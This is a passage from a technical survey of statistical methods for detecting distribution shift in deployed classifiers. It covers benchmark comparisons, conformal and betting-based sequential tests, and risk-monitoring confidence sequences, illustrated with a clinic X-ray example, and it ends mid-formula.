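Rabanser and colleagues asked which detectors work in practice when nobody knows the kind of shift in advance. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. To the target images they applied ten artificial shifts:

- random noise at three strengths;
- rotation, displacement and zoom, also at three strengths;
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier err;
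- the removal of some or all images of one class, a pure label shift;
- two combinations of altered images and changed class proportions.

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The target samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, and every test ran at the 5% significance level on five random splits of the data.

Most of the detectors reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers, then applied a two-sample test. Some reductions, such as principal component analysis, random projections and autoencoders (networks that compress an image), produced 32 numbers. Another used the ten class probabilities from a classifier already trained on the source data. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each selected detector raised an alarm, averaged over all the shifts. The kernel tests used at most 1,000 images because they require a lot of computation.

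| Representation and test | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 25% | 50% | – |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared | 12% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 26% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 22% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 40% | 61% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell source from target | 11% | 51% | 67% |

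The best detector applied a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class probability from the trained classifier. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that it worked so well on shifts other than label shift, and that separate tests could compete with joint ones despite the Bonferroni correction.

This is partly because the correction reduces the test's power only a little here. With ten probabilities, the smallest p-value has to fall below 0.5%, whereas with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it has to fall below 0.0064%. Probabilities also contain more information than predicted classes, since a distorted image can make the classifier less certain without changing its prediction. And the classifier is already trained, so all the new data can be used for the test. A classifier that tells source from target needs half the data for training, which would explain its poor results in small samples.

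The comparison also depends on which shifts are included. At 1,000 images, the best detector led the untrained autoencoder with MMD by nine percentage points. Its largest advantage was on adversarial images, where it raised an alarm in 83% of comparisons and the autoencoder did so in 40%. These images are designed to disturb a classifier's output, which favors a test on that output. Without them, the lead would shrink to about five points. On strong noise, the order reversed, and the test on the classifier's probabilities raised an alarm in 87% of comparisons, while the autoencoder did so in 100%.

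The averages also cover both shifts that were easy to detect and others that were nearly undetectable. The best detector caught every combined shift at 1,000 images but only 10% of the weakest noise shifts, even at 10,000. Removing images of one class, the case for which Lipton and colleagues designed their test, was also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 40% at 1,000 images. The changes were often small. For example, removing a tenth of one of ten equal classes lowers its share only from 10% to 9.1%.

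### Judging harm from the most unusual cases

Rabanser and colleagues also tried to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They took the target images that a classifier most confidently distinguished from the source, obtained their true labels, and measured the original model's accuracy on them. They considered the shift harmful if the accuracy was low. They say this needs one label for every 100 to 1,000 images in the sample.

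In one experiment, the source data were photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles, and the target data were photographs of the same objects from the opposite side. The tests detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The tests also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The harm check classified this shift as harmless.

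The check helps find out what has gone wrong, but it selects the most unusual cases, so it does not estimate the risk on the target. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% on the source and 60% on a new kind of image that makes up 5% of the target. A check that picked only the new images would give an error rate of 60%. The overall error rate on the target would be 4.9%, a rise of less than three points, which is benign under a five-point tolerance. The user also chooses the accuracy threshold without a stated type I error. If P(Y|X) changes while the inputs stay the same, there are no unusual images to find, so the check can miss the harm entirely.

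### The 2026 reproduction

In 2026, Pullu and colleagues published a reproduction of part of the benchmark. They reran three detectors: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on raw pixels, the same test after random projections, and MMD. Averaged over sample sizes, each detector's rate differed from the original by between 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points. For MMD at 1,000 images and the raw-pixel test at 10,000, the difference was 0.7 points.

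The random-projection test reproduced less well. Its detection rate was about 14 points lower than the original at both 10 and 1,000 images. The gap at 10 images may arise because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has few possible p-values with so small a sample, but Pullu and colleagues could not fully explain the gap at 1,000.

They also reported the two image collections separately, and the results differed considerably between them. At 1,000 images, all three detectors caught every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. Neither Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected any of the adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images, and MMD detected 7%, or one comparison in 15. When images of one class were missing, MMD detected the shift in 60% of the MNIST comparisons and 27% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The average, about 43%, is close to the 40% that Rabanser and colleagues had reported for the classifier's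 probabilities. Each average comes from only 30 comparisons, so neither method is clearly better at detecting this pure label shift.

Pullu and colleagues did not rerun the harm check or the test on the classifier's probabilities, which had won the benchmark. Their results do support the original detection rates for the raw-pixel test and MMD. The other evidence on how the tests rank comes from medical images and is mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a benchmark by Koch and colleagues on retinal photographs in which output tests detected the shifts more accurately than MMD. In Roschewitz and colleagues' own scanner experiments, however, MMD on image features did far better than output tests.

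## Sequential tests for any departure from the reference data

Before a clinic can run a one-off test, it has to choose how many X-rays to collect. A faulty scanner might show up in 50, so waiting for 1,000 would waste weeks, but detecting a slight change might take all 1,000. Testing at both points increases the chance of a false alarm. The clinic also cannot know when a change will come, since a model may work normally for years first. Labels often arrive too late to give an early warning. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

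A sequential test needs no fixed sample size because it accumulates evidence with each observation. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, require such a test to keep false alarms rare however long it runs and to detect a shift quickly whenever it happens. Betting meets the first requirement almost automatically, but quick detection is harder and is the focus of most recent research.

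### Betting against the null hypothesis

A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation. She can use everything she has seen so far to choose her bet, but the bet must multiply her wealth by a factor that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. No strategy can therefore make a profit on average under the null hypothesis. If her wealth still grows to 20, either she has been lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

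Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often she can be that lucky. Under the null hypothesis,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. Her expected final wealth is at least 20 times the probability of getting there. Her bets cannot raise her expected wealth above 1, so that probability is at most 1/20, however many bets she makes. A clinic that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 can therefore check after every X-ray, for as long as it likes, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

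### Conformal test martingales

To offer fair odds on the next X-ray, the clinic would need to know the distribution of X-rays, which it doesn't. Vovk and colleagues avoid this problem by betting on ranks. If the data are exchangeable, the newest observation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, whatever the distribution. Their conformal test martingale has four steps:

1. Score. Reduce each observation to one number that measures how unusual it is. Without labels, this could be the model's uncertainty about an X-ray. With labels, it could be the size of the prediction error.
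2. Conformal p-value. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, including itself. The p-value is the share of scores that are higher, with a random fraction of any ties added.
3. Bet. Multiply the wealth by a function of the p-value that has an average of 1 between 0 and 1.
4. Alarm. Stop when the wealth reaches 1/α.

Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which makes every bet of this form fair.

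One such bet multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p, so the wealth grows when p is below 0.25 and shrinks when p is above it. Suppose the first three p-values are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04. The factors are 2.5, 5 and 2.5, so the wealth goes from 1 to 2.5, then 12.5, then 31.25. The wealth now exceeds 20, so the clinic raises an alarm at α = 0.05 after three X-rays.

The general form of the bet is εp^(ε−1), with ε between 0 and 1. The bet above uses ε = 0.5. A smaller ε stakes more on very small p-values. With ε = 0.1, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 6.3 instead of 5, but a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.19 instead of 0.71.

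These bets lose money if the shift makes scores unusually low, because the p-values then cluster near 1. A two-sided bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + η(p − 0.5), where she chooses η between −2 and 2 based on the earlier p-values. If those were mostly above 0.5, she picks a positive η. With η = 1, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies her wealth by 1.4.

The test can detect only changes that affect the scores. If a new scanner makes the model wrong but no less confident, a score based on the model's uncertainty provides no evidence of the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas also object that the method depends heavily on the choice of score.

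The test can also miss some shifts because of the choice of bet. If the scores spread out evenly in both directions, the average p-value stays at 0.5, and the two-sided bet earns nothing in the long run.

The null hypothesis, that the data are exchangeable, is also slightly different from "source and target are the same". If the target differed from the source from the first day but never changed afterwards, the target data alone would be exchangeable, and the test could not detect the difference. The clinic can avoid this by starting the ranking with scores from source X-rays. These should be held out from training, since models tend to be more certain about their training data.

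### How shifted data weaken the evidence

Every new score joins the pool used to rank later ones. After a shift, the pool contains more and more shifted scores, so each new one looks less unusual. Researchers call this test-time contamination. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) shows it in a stream that shifts after 300 observations. The p-values jump away from 0.5, then drift back towards it although the shift persists.

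*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* splits each p-value into a part from the observations before the change and a part from those after it. The split makes the size of the effect easy to work out. Suppose that shifted scores would have an average p-value of 0.5 − d if the clinic ranked them only against unshifted scores. Against other shifted scores, their average is 0.5. With T unshifted and ℓ shifted scores in the pool, the average p-value is therefore about

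0.5 − d × T/(T + ℓ).

With d = 0.2 and 100 unshifted scores, the average starts at 0.30. It rises to 0.40 after 100 shifted scores and to 0.48 after 900.

The evidence may fade before the wealth reaches 20. For small deviations, a well-chosen two-sided bet adds about six times the squared deviation to the logarithm of the wealth at each step. Over an endless stream, these gains total about 6d²T. If d = 0.05 and there are T = 100 unshifted scores, the total is 1.5, which multiplies the wealth by about 4.5. The clinic would probably never raise an alarm, however long the shift lasted. With 1,000 unshifted scores, the total would be 15, far more than the 3.0 needed to reach 20. Contamination is most serious when the shift is weak and comes early. A strong shift usually triggers the alarm before the evidence fades.

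Shaer and colleagues point out that standard conformal test martingales have no general guarantee of ever detecting a shift.

### Keeping the reference data fixed

An obvious remedy, ranking every new score against the same n source scores and never adding to them, breaks the guarantee on false alarms. The source scores are a sample, and by chance they may be slightly low or high. New scores from the same distribution will then have an average p-value that differs slightly from 0.5, typically by about 0.03 with 100 source scores, and the difference never goes away. A gambler who notices it can keep making money from it, and by the approximation above her wealth would reach 20 after about 600 observations, even though the distribution had not changed. In Shaer and colleagues' simulations, this method produced too many false alarms, particularly with small reference sets.

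Their solution is to charge for each bet. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band around the source sample's cumulative distribution that contains the true one everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ. Its half-width is

ε_n = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The gambler then multiplies her wealth by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε_n.

The last term cancels any profit she could make from an unrepresentative source sample. With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, ε_n is 0.043. If η = 1, a p-value of 0.8 gives a factor of 1.257, but a p-value of 0.52 gives 0.977, a small loss.

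This also limits what the test can detect. The gambler profits in the long run only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than the width of the band. With 100 source scores the width is 0.136, so she would never profit systematically from a shift that moved the average to 0.6. She would profit from that shift with 500 scores, because the width falls to 0.061. Shaer and colleagues report that their method is faster and more powerful than the standard martingale when the reference set is reasonably large, for example more than 500 scores. They also prove that it eventually detects any shift that is large enough relative to the band.

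The probability of a false alarm is at most α if the band contains the true distribution, but the band misses it with probability up to δ. Liu and colleagues give the overall bound as α + (1 − α)δ. With α and δ both set to 5%, this is 9.75%, almost twice the bound for a standard martingale at the same α.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) removes the need for a separate allowance for sampling error. Ranks against a fixed sample depend on each other, but under the null hypothesis the probability of each possible next rank has an exact formula given the earlier ones. For example, nine source scores divide the line into ten gaps, and the first new score has a 10% chance of landing in each. If it lands in the top gap, that gap is probably wider than average, and the chance that the next score lands there too is 2/11, or 18%. In general, if there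 are n source scores and c of the first t new scores landed in a given gap, the next score has a (c + 1)/(n + 1 + t) chance of landing there. Bets at these odds are fair under the null hypothesis.

### Shifts after a long quiet period

A fixed reference set does not solve the problem of wealth lost before the shift. Under the null hypothesis, a bet that is fair on average still usually loses. The bet 0.5/√p typically reduces wealth by about 18% per observation, because many small losses outweigh a few large gains. After 1,000 unshifted X-rays, the wealth would be around 10⁻⁸⁴. A gambler starting with a wealth of 1 would need four consecutive p-values of 0.04 to reach 20, while this one would need about 215.

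Smaller bets lose less, but Shaer and colleagues' charge makes every bet cost something. Liu and colleagues prove that if the gambler makes the same bet throughout, and that bet loses on average before the shift, the expected detection delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period. Shaer and colleagues adjust the bet as data arrive, set bets below a cut-off to zero and place none during a warm-up period. These measures reduce the losses, but the user must choose the cut-off and the warm-up length. The best choice depends on the length of the quiet period, which the user doesn't know in advance.

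The method of Liu and colleagues works like a group of gamblers, one for each observation, who share an initial wealth of 1. The gambler assigned to observation s keeps her share in cash until then, so she loses nothing beforehand. She then divides her money among cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones, using a universal portfolio. This strategy averages over every fixed way of dividing the money and gives more weight to those that have done well. After 50 observations, her wealth is at worst about 1/100 of what the best fixed division would have earned. The user chooses only α and δ.

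The shares must add up to 1 over an endless stream, but they should shrink as slowly as possible. Liu and colleagues use

π_s = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

The gambler who starts after 4,000 quiet observations receives about 2.5 millionths of the starting wealth, so she has to multiply her share by 8 million to reach 20 on her own. Because betting gains multiply, the time she needs depends mainly on the logarithm of that factor, which is 15.9, compared with 3.0 for a gambler who starts with the full amount. Another 4,000 quiet observations would raise it only to 16.7.

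In the experiments, the reference scores came from a standard normal distribution and the shift raised the mean by one standard deviation. Shaer and colleagues' method had a median detection delay of 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 observations without a shift. In the later case, the new method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, while Shaer and colleagues' method needed 245.

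The second experiment used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise. The score was a classifier's uncertainty, and the reference set had 1,000 images. When the shift came after 8,000 clean images, the new method took a median of 51 images to detect it, and the older one took 245. This advantage depends on a long period before the shift. When the shift came at the start, all the methods performed about equally well on the artificial data. On ImageNet-C, the older methods were faster when the shift came after 125 clean images.

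False alarm rates stayed below 5%, except for the standard martingale's 10% on ImageNet-C with 4,000 reference images. That experiment used only ten random seeds, so one unlucky seed could explain the high rate.

The computation may take too much time and memory in practice. Liu and colleagues found an algorithm faster than the direct one, but its running time still grows slightly faster than the square of the number of observations, and its memory use grows with the square. A system that monitors millions of transactions could hardly run it unchanged.

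### Why the delay must grow

Liu and colleagues also prove that no other method can avoid a growing delay if it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Let P be the distribution before the shift and Q the one after it. For every large t, there is a shift time between t and 2t at which the expected delay is at least of order

ln(t/α) / KL(Q‖P).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures the average evidence against P from one observation drawn from Q. The result holds even for a detector that knows both distributions in advance.

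The proof divides the permitted probability of a false alarm among windows of the stream. Suppose observations 4,001 to 8,000 are split into 100 windows of 40. If nothing changes, the probabilities of an alarm in each window add up to at most 5%, so at least one window has a probability of 0.05% or less. To have an even chance of detecting a shift within 40 observations when it occurs at the start of that window, the detector must be at least 1,000 times as likely to raise an alarm there as it would be without the shift. Forty observations may not provide enough evidence for that. A longer stream has more windows, so the limit on the smallest probability is lower, and the evidence required grows with the logarithm of the number of windows.

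A detector can be fast at particular times if it allocates more of its false-alarm budget to them, but it cannot be equally fast at all times. Detectors that limit only the average run length avoid this limitation because they allow a false alarm to happen eventually.

The restarting method's expected delay also grows with the logarithm of the shift time, which is the best possible growth rate. But the theoretical bound on the delay itself is loose. For the normal example, with a 95% band and a shift after 4,000 observations, Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees an expected delay of at most about 16,000 observations. In the experiment, the method detected nine out of ten shifts within 72. The theory also assumes that the distribution changes once and then stays the same, so it doesn't cover gradual or recurring shifts, although their experiments include gradual ones.

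### Watching for one kind of shift

Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, deliberately choose a different guarantee. They adapt the classifier test to a stream of inputs. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. Take one new target input and draw one source input at random.
2. Ask the current classifier which is which, and record whether each answer is correct.
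3. Compute a confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy over the last w steps, and raise an alarm if the interval excludes 50%.
4. Train the classifier on the two inputs.

Each input is new to the classifier in step 2, so the clinic does not have to set data aside for testing. With w = 100, the two-sided interval covers 200 answers, and at the 5% level the algorithm raises an alarm if 115 or more are correct or if 85 or fewer are.

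The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each step separately. Over 10,000 steps without a shift, the test could raise up to 500 false alarms on average, though many would come in clusters because neighbouring windows share most of their data. Jang and colleagues argue that a limit over all time would make it impossible to guarantee the detection of later shifts. This is true for a window of fixed size. With w = 10, the strongest possible evidence is 20 correct answers out of 20, which happens by chance about once in a million. To keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5% forever, the significance level for each step has to keep falling, and eventually even a perfect score would not be enough to detect a shift.

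The argument does not extend to tests that accumulate evidence without a fixed window. Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds for a shift that begins after any number of unshifted observations, if the shift is large enough for their bets to detect. But a windowed test drops old data, so it can also show when a shift has ended.

For label shift, the clinic can calculate a good bet directly. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses a classifier's predictions to approximate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is after the change than before it. Under label shift, this ratio is

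Σ_y [P_T(Y = y) / P_S(Y = y)] × P_S(Y = y | X = x),

and the classifier estimates the last factor. Suppose the clinic wants to detect a rise in pneumonia from 0.1% to 5%. An X-ray to which the classifier gives a 2% chance of pneumonia has a ratio of 50 × 0.02 + 0.951 × 0.98 = 1.93, so it almost doubles the evidence for an outbreak. An X-ray with almost no chance of pneumonia reduces the evidence by about 5%. As a bet, the ratio is fair if the classifier's average predicted probability on source data equals the true prevalence there. It works best if the clinic guesses the new prevalence correctly.

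Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, consider a case where a few labels are available. Each week, the clinic might have 50 confirmed diagnoses and 1,000 X-rays without one. It trains a small model on the 50 and uses it to predict the labels of the 1,000. It then computes a positive number K₀ that is larger when the model predicts more cases of pneumonia. Next, it repeats the whole procedure on M artificial datasets drawn from the null distribution, which gives K₁ to K_M. The factor for the week's bet is

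(M + 1)K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M).

If the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is exchangeable with the artificial ones, so each K is equally likely to be in the numerator. The possible factors average exactly 1, which makes the bet fair however bad the model is. With M = 19 and a K₀ three times as large as each of the others, the factor is 60/22 = 2.73. Three such weeks in a row bring the wealth to 20.3 and trigger an alarm.

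Such an alarm is evidence that the class proportions have changed if P(X|Y) is assumed fixed, or that P(Y|X) has changed if P(X) is assumed fixed. The data do not show which assumption is right, and a change in scanners could trigger the alarm whichever assumption is made.

The clinic must also be able to draw data from the null distribution. Tenzer and colleagues show that if it can only approximate that distribution, the bound on the false alarm rate increases by the total variation distance between the true and approximate distributions of the whole stream. This distance can grow over time. An error of 0.1% per week could add up to as much as ten percentage points after 100 weeks, so the guarantee is useful over long periods only if the approximation is very good. In their experiments, the method increased power even with inaccurate predictions and relatively few unlabelled cases.

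If every case has a label, the clinic can test for two kinds of change at once. In *Testing for concept shift online* (2020), Vovk studies martingales that are the product of two others. One factor detects label shift. The other factor detects changes in P(X|Y), which the paper calls concept shift, by comparing inputs that have the same label. An outbreak would raise the first factor, and a new scanner would raise the second.

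Suppose the first factor is 2 and the second is 15. Their product, 30, is enough for an alarm at the 5% level, although 15 alone would not be, and the factors suggest that the scanner is the cause. If the clinic wanted to raise an alarm whenever the product or either factor was high, a threshold of 60 for each of the three would keep the total false alarm probability at or below 5%. *Testing for concept shift online* reports preliminary results on one dataset in which such a product greatly improved on earlier martingales.

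### Adapting to mild covariate shift

After an alarm from any of these tests, the clinic still has to decide what to do. A mild covariate shift may not require retraining. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighted conformal test martingales that adapt to such shifts as data arrive and raise an alarm for more serious shifts.

The weights change how the clinic ranks a new case. Suppose 20 of 100 source patients are over 80, and the model's errors are larger for this group than for anyone else. In the target, 60% of patients are over 80. For a typical new patient over 80, ten of the 20 older source patients have larger errors, so the unweighted p-value is about 10/100, or 0.10. Since most new patients are over 80, small p-values will be common and an ordinary martingale will grow.

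The weighted version gives each source patient over 80 a weight of 3, because their share has risen from 20% to 60%, and each younger patient a weight of 0.5. The ten patients with larger errors now have a total weight of 30 out of 100, so the p-value is 0.30, the middle of the top 60%, where a typical patient over 80 belongs. The p-values become uniform again and the wealth does not grow. Liu and colleagues describe the null hypothesis as now allowing P(X) to change as long as P(Y|X) stays the same.

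Weighting might fail to make the p-values uniform for two main reasons. If P(Y|X) has changed, older patients may have larger errors than similar patients had in the source, and reweighting the source patients won't correct that. Or the clinic may start to admit children when the source contains none, so there are no similar patients to give more weight to. Prinster and colleagues diagnose the shifts that trigger an alarm as either concept shift, as in the first case, or extreme covariate shift, as in the second. They report better performance than existing methods on real datasets.

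The diagnosis depends on weights that the clinic has to estimate from data. Bad estimates could make a harmless covariate shift look like a concept shift, much as they caused false alarms in Hu and Lei's test. Prinster and colleagues also call a shift "harmful" when the method cannot easily adapt to it, which does not require a measured rise in risk. The benign label shift in the Gaussian example violates their null hypothesis, so an alarm there would be correct.

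## Sequential tests for a rise in the model's risk

Once a clinic has confirmed diagnoses for some of its new patients, it can measure the model's error rate directly and compare it with the rate before deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas base their test on this comparison. An alarm means the risk has risen by more than the tolerance, whatever kind of shift caused the rise.

They also show why a test for any change is a poor substitute for a test for a rise in risk. In simulations, they used conformal test martingales to monitor a classifier for the two overlapping Gaussian classes, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Class 1 made up 25% of the source. The best rule for that source misclassifies 32.6% of class 1 and 6.1% of class 0, for an overall error rate of 12.7%. If an increase of up to five percentage points in the error rate is tolerated, label shift becomes harmful when class 1 exceeds about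 44% of the target.

In one simulation the share of class 1 rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which is benign until the end. In another it rose from 50% to 85%, which is harmful throughout. The martingales behaved similarly in both, even though their scores used the true labels and reflected how badly the model had done. In a third simulation the share jumped from 25% to 75% after 100 observations, which doubled the error rate to 26%, yet only a small fraction of the 50 martingales detected it. Test-time contamination explains part of that failure, and the newer methods with a fixed reference set avoid it. But those methods could still raise an alarm for the benign drift, because the distribution does change.

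### The hypotheses

The null hypothesis R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ε_tol applies to a target distribution that stays the same. If the target keeps changing, there is no single R_T. Podkopaev and Ramdas then use the running risk,

R̄_t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t) / t,

where R_i is the expected loss on the i-th target case. The null hypothesis becomes that R̄_t never exceeds R_S(f) + ε_tol. The cases must be independent, but each may come from a different distribution.

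The loss must also be bounded, because otherwise a finite sample cannot rule out a rare loss large enough to change the average. The error rate and the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome) meet this requirement, but the logarithmic loss can be arbitrarily large for a single confident mistake.

### Confidence sequences

The clinic must estimate both risks from samples. The source sample is a fixed set of labelled cases, so the clinic can compute an ordinary upper confidence bound once. The target sample keeps growing, and checking an ordinary lower bound after every new diagnosis would make an error more likely, just as repeated testing does.

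A confidence sequence solves this problem. For the target risk, it consists of lower bounds L_1, L_2, … that satisfy

P(L_t ≤ R_T for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ_T.

One way to construct it uses the betting argument from the previous section. For every possible value m of the risk, imagine a gambler who bets that the true risk is higher. A new loss Z multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(Z − m),

where she chooses λ before seeing Z. If the true risk is m, the bet is fair, so her wealth has at most a δ_T chance of ever reaching 1/δ_T. The clinic rules out every m whose gambler has reached that level. The lower bound L_t is the smallest value left.

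For example, if m = 0.15 and λ = 1, each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.85 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.85. If the true error rate is 30%, her wealth grows by about 7% per patient and reaches 40, the threshold for δ_T = 0.025, after about 52 patients. The clinic can then rule out an error rate of 15% or less.

The clinic could instead correct ordinary bounds for repeated checks by giving each check a share of the permitted error probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this with shares that shrink with the square of the number of checks. The resulting bounds were looser than the betting bounds, even when they checked only once every 25 observations.

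The betting bound assumes that every loss has the same mean, which fails if the target distribution drifts. For the running risk, they use a different confidence sequence, the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the mean to change. Even on data without drift, the betting bound was generally tighter only for small samples.

### From two bounds to an alarm

The monitoring algorithm has four steps:

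1. Choose a loss, a tolerance ε_tol and two error probabilities, δ_S and δ_T, that add up to the permitted false alarm probability δ.
2. Use labelled source cases that played no part in training to compute an upper bound U_S, which is at least R_S with probability 1 − δ_S or more.
3. Update the lower bound L_t whenever new labels arrive, singly or in batches.
4. Raise an alarm when L_t > U_S + ε_tol.

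If the null hypothesis is true and both bounds are correct, then L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U_S + ε_tol, so there can be no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires U_S to be below R_S, or L_t to be above R_T at some time. The first has probability at most δ_S and the second at most δ_T, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T = δ, even if the two errors are dependent.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple source bound. With n_S labelled cases, it adds a margin of

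√(ln(1/δ_S) / (2n_S))

to the observed risk. If the model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 source patients and δ_S = 0.025, the margin is 0.043. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm threshold is 0.10 + 0.043 + 0.05 = 0.193.

Some harmful shifts will then go undetected. If the true source risk is 10%, a target risk of 18% exceeds the tolerance. But L_t will almost always stay below 18%, and it must reach 19.3% to trigger the alarm, so collecting more target labels will not help. Collecting more source labels would help, because 10,000 of them reduce the margin to 1.4 percentage points and the threshold to 16.4%.

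A tighter bound also lets the test detect a rise sooner. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 can have, 0.25, but the variance is only 0.09 when the error rate is 10%. Variance-adaptive bounds estimate the variance from the data. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, they gave a margin of about 0.025 with 1,000 source cases, which would lower the clinic's threshold from 0.193 to 0.175. If the error rate were 30% from the first day, a gambler with a well-chosen bet would then need about 79 labels to pass the threshold, instead of 113.

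The guarantee also assumes that the labelled patients are representative. If the clinic confirms diagnoses mainly for patients the model has flagged, it will see the false positives but few of the missed cases. The test would then monitor the risk among flagged patients, which could stay steady while the model missed more and more disease.

### What the experiments found

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the algorithm on the overlapping Gaussian classes, again with class 1 at 25% of the source and a tolerance of 0.05. They tried 20 class proportions in the target, from 10% to 90%. For each, they drew 40 batches of 50 target cases and repeated the experiment 250 times. The tests with variance-adaptive bounds had more power and raised an alarm after fewer cases than the test with Hoeffding's bound, and the betting bounds did best.

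With a source margin of 0.025, the typical alarm threshold is about 20.2%, and the true error rate reaches it only when class 1 makes up 53% of the target. The test would therefore usually miss label shifts that bring class 1 to between 44% and 53%, even though these are harmful by definition.

A covariate shift can also be harmful. In another simulation, half the points lay near the centre of a circle and half near its edge, and the label depended only on the distance from the centre. In the source, the outer points covered only a third of the circle, on one side, so a straight line separated the classes well. In the target, the outer points surrounded the centre, and the line no longer did. With 100 source cases and a tolerance of 10%, the test detected the harm after a small number of target cases.

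Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean digits and monitored it on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with artificial corruptions, in batches of 50 images with a tolerance of 10%. Over 50 runs, only translation, which moves the digit within the image, was consistently harmful. Five newly trained networks gave the same result. Translation is arguably the corruption that troubles a person least; the others included motion blur and zigzag lines across the digit. This supports measuring the loss, since how different the images look would be a poor guide to harm.

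The experiment on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels. The loss was 1 when the set left out the true label. The researchers had tuned the model so that, with 95% confidence, its sets would miss the true label for at most 10% of clean images, and they set the tolerance to 0.05. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently triggered an alarm. When they made the sets larger, aiming for a 5% miss rate, fog did less damage, but the heaviest level still consistently triggered an alarm.

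### The problem with a running average

In these image experiments, the corruption was present from the first target image. A deployed model may work well for years before it fails, and its running risk then rises slowly because the average still includes the low losses from those years.

Suppose the clinic's model has an error rate of 10% on its first 10,000 patients, and then the rate jumps to 30%. After m more patients, the running risk is

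(1,000 + 0.3m) / (10,000 + m).

With a source risk of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the running average of the risk exceeds the 15% limit only when m reaches 3,334. The clinic would have to wait that long even if it knew every risk exactly. By then, the model would have made about 667 more errors than at its old error rate. With the alarm threshold of 0.193, the wait would be at least 8,692 patients, even without allowing for uncertainty in the target estimate.

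More precise bounds cannot shorten the first wait, because the null hypothesis about the running risk is true until the 3,334th patient and any earlier alarm would be false. A failure lasting 500 patients would raise the running risk to only about 11%, so the null hypothesis would remain true throughout.

The effect is smaller when the model deteriorates early. Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated a gradual drift, in which class 1 started at 25% of the target and rose by ten percentage points every 200 cases, up to 85%. Their test consistently detected the increase in running risk. But with a tolerance of five points, the current risk becomes harmful after 400 cases, and the running risk only after about 945.

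### Testing the risk at every step

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the null hypothesis that the risk at every step, given everything observed so far, is at most a fixed limit ε. In the clinic's example, the jump to 30% makes this hypothesis false immediately. The paper also drops the requirement that cases be independent.

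The test needs only one gambler, whose wealth after t losses is

M_t = (1 + λ_1(Z_1 − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(Z_t − ε)),

with each λ_i chosen from earlier data and kept between 0 and 1/ε. If the risk never exceeds ε, no bet is profitable on average, so an alarm at M_t ≥ 1/δ has a false alarm probability of at most δ. The limit can be a fixed standard, such as an error rate of 15%. To keep the comparison with the source, the clinic could set ε to U_S + ε_tol and add δ_S to the false alarm probability, as before.

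Even with the changed hypothesis, detection can still be slow. A gambler who bet λ = 1 against a limit of 15% throughout the good period would then need about 12,000 patients at the new error rate to recover her losses and raise an alarm. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay that also grows in proportion to the length of the period before the violation.

In their experiments they use a more cautious bet,

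λ = (μ̂ − ε) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − ε)²),

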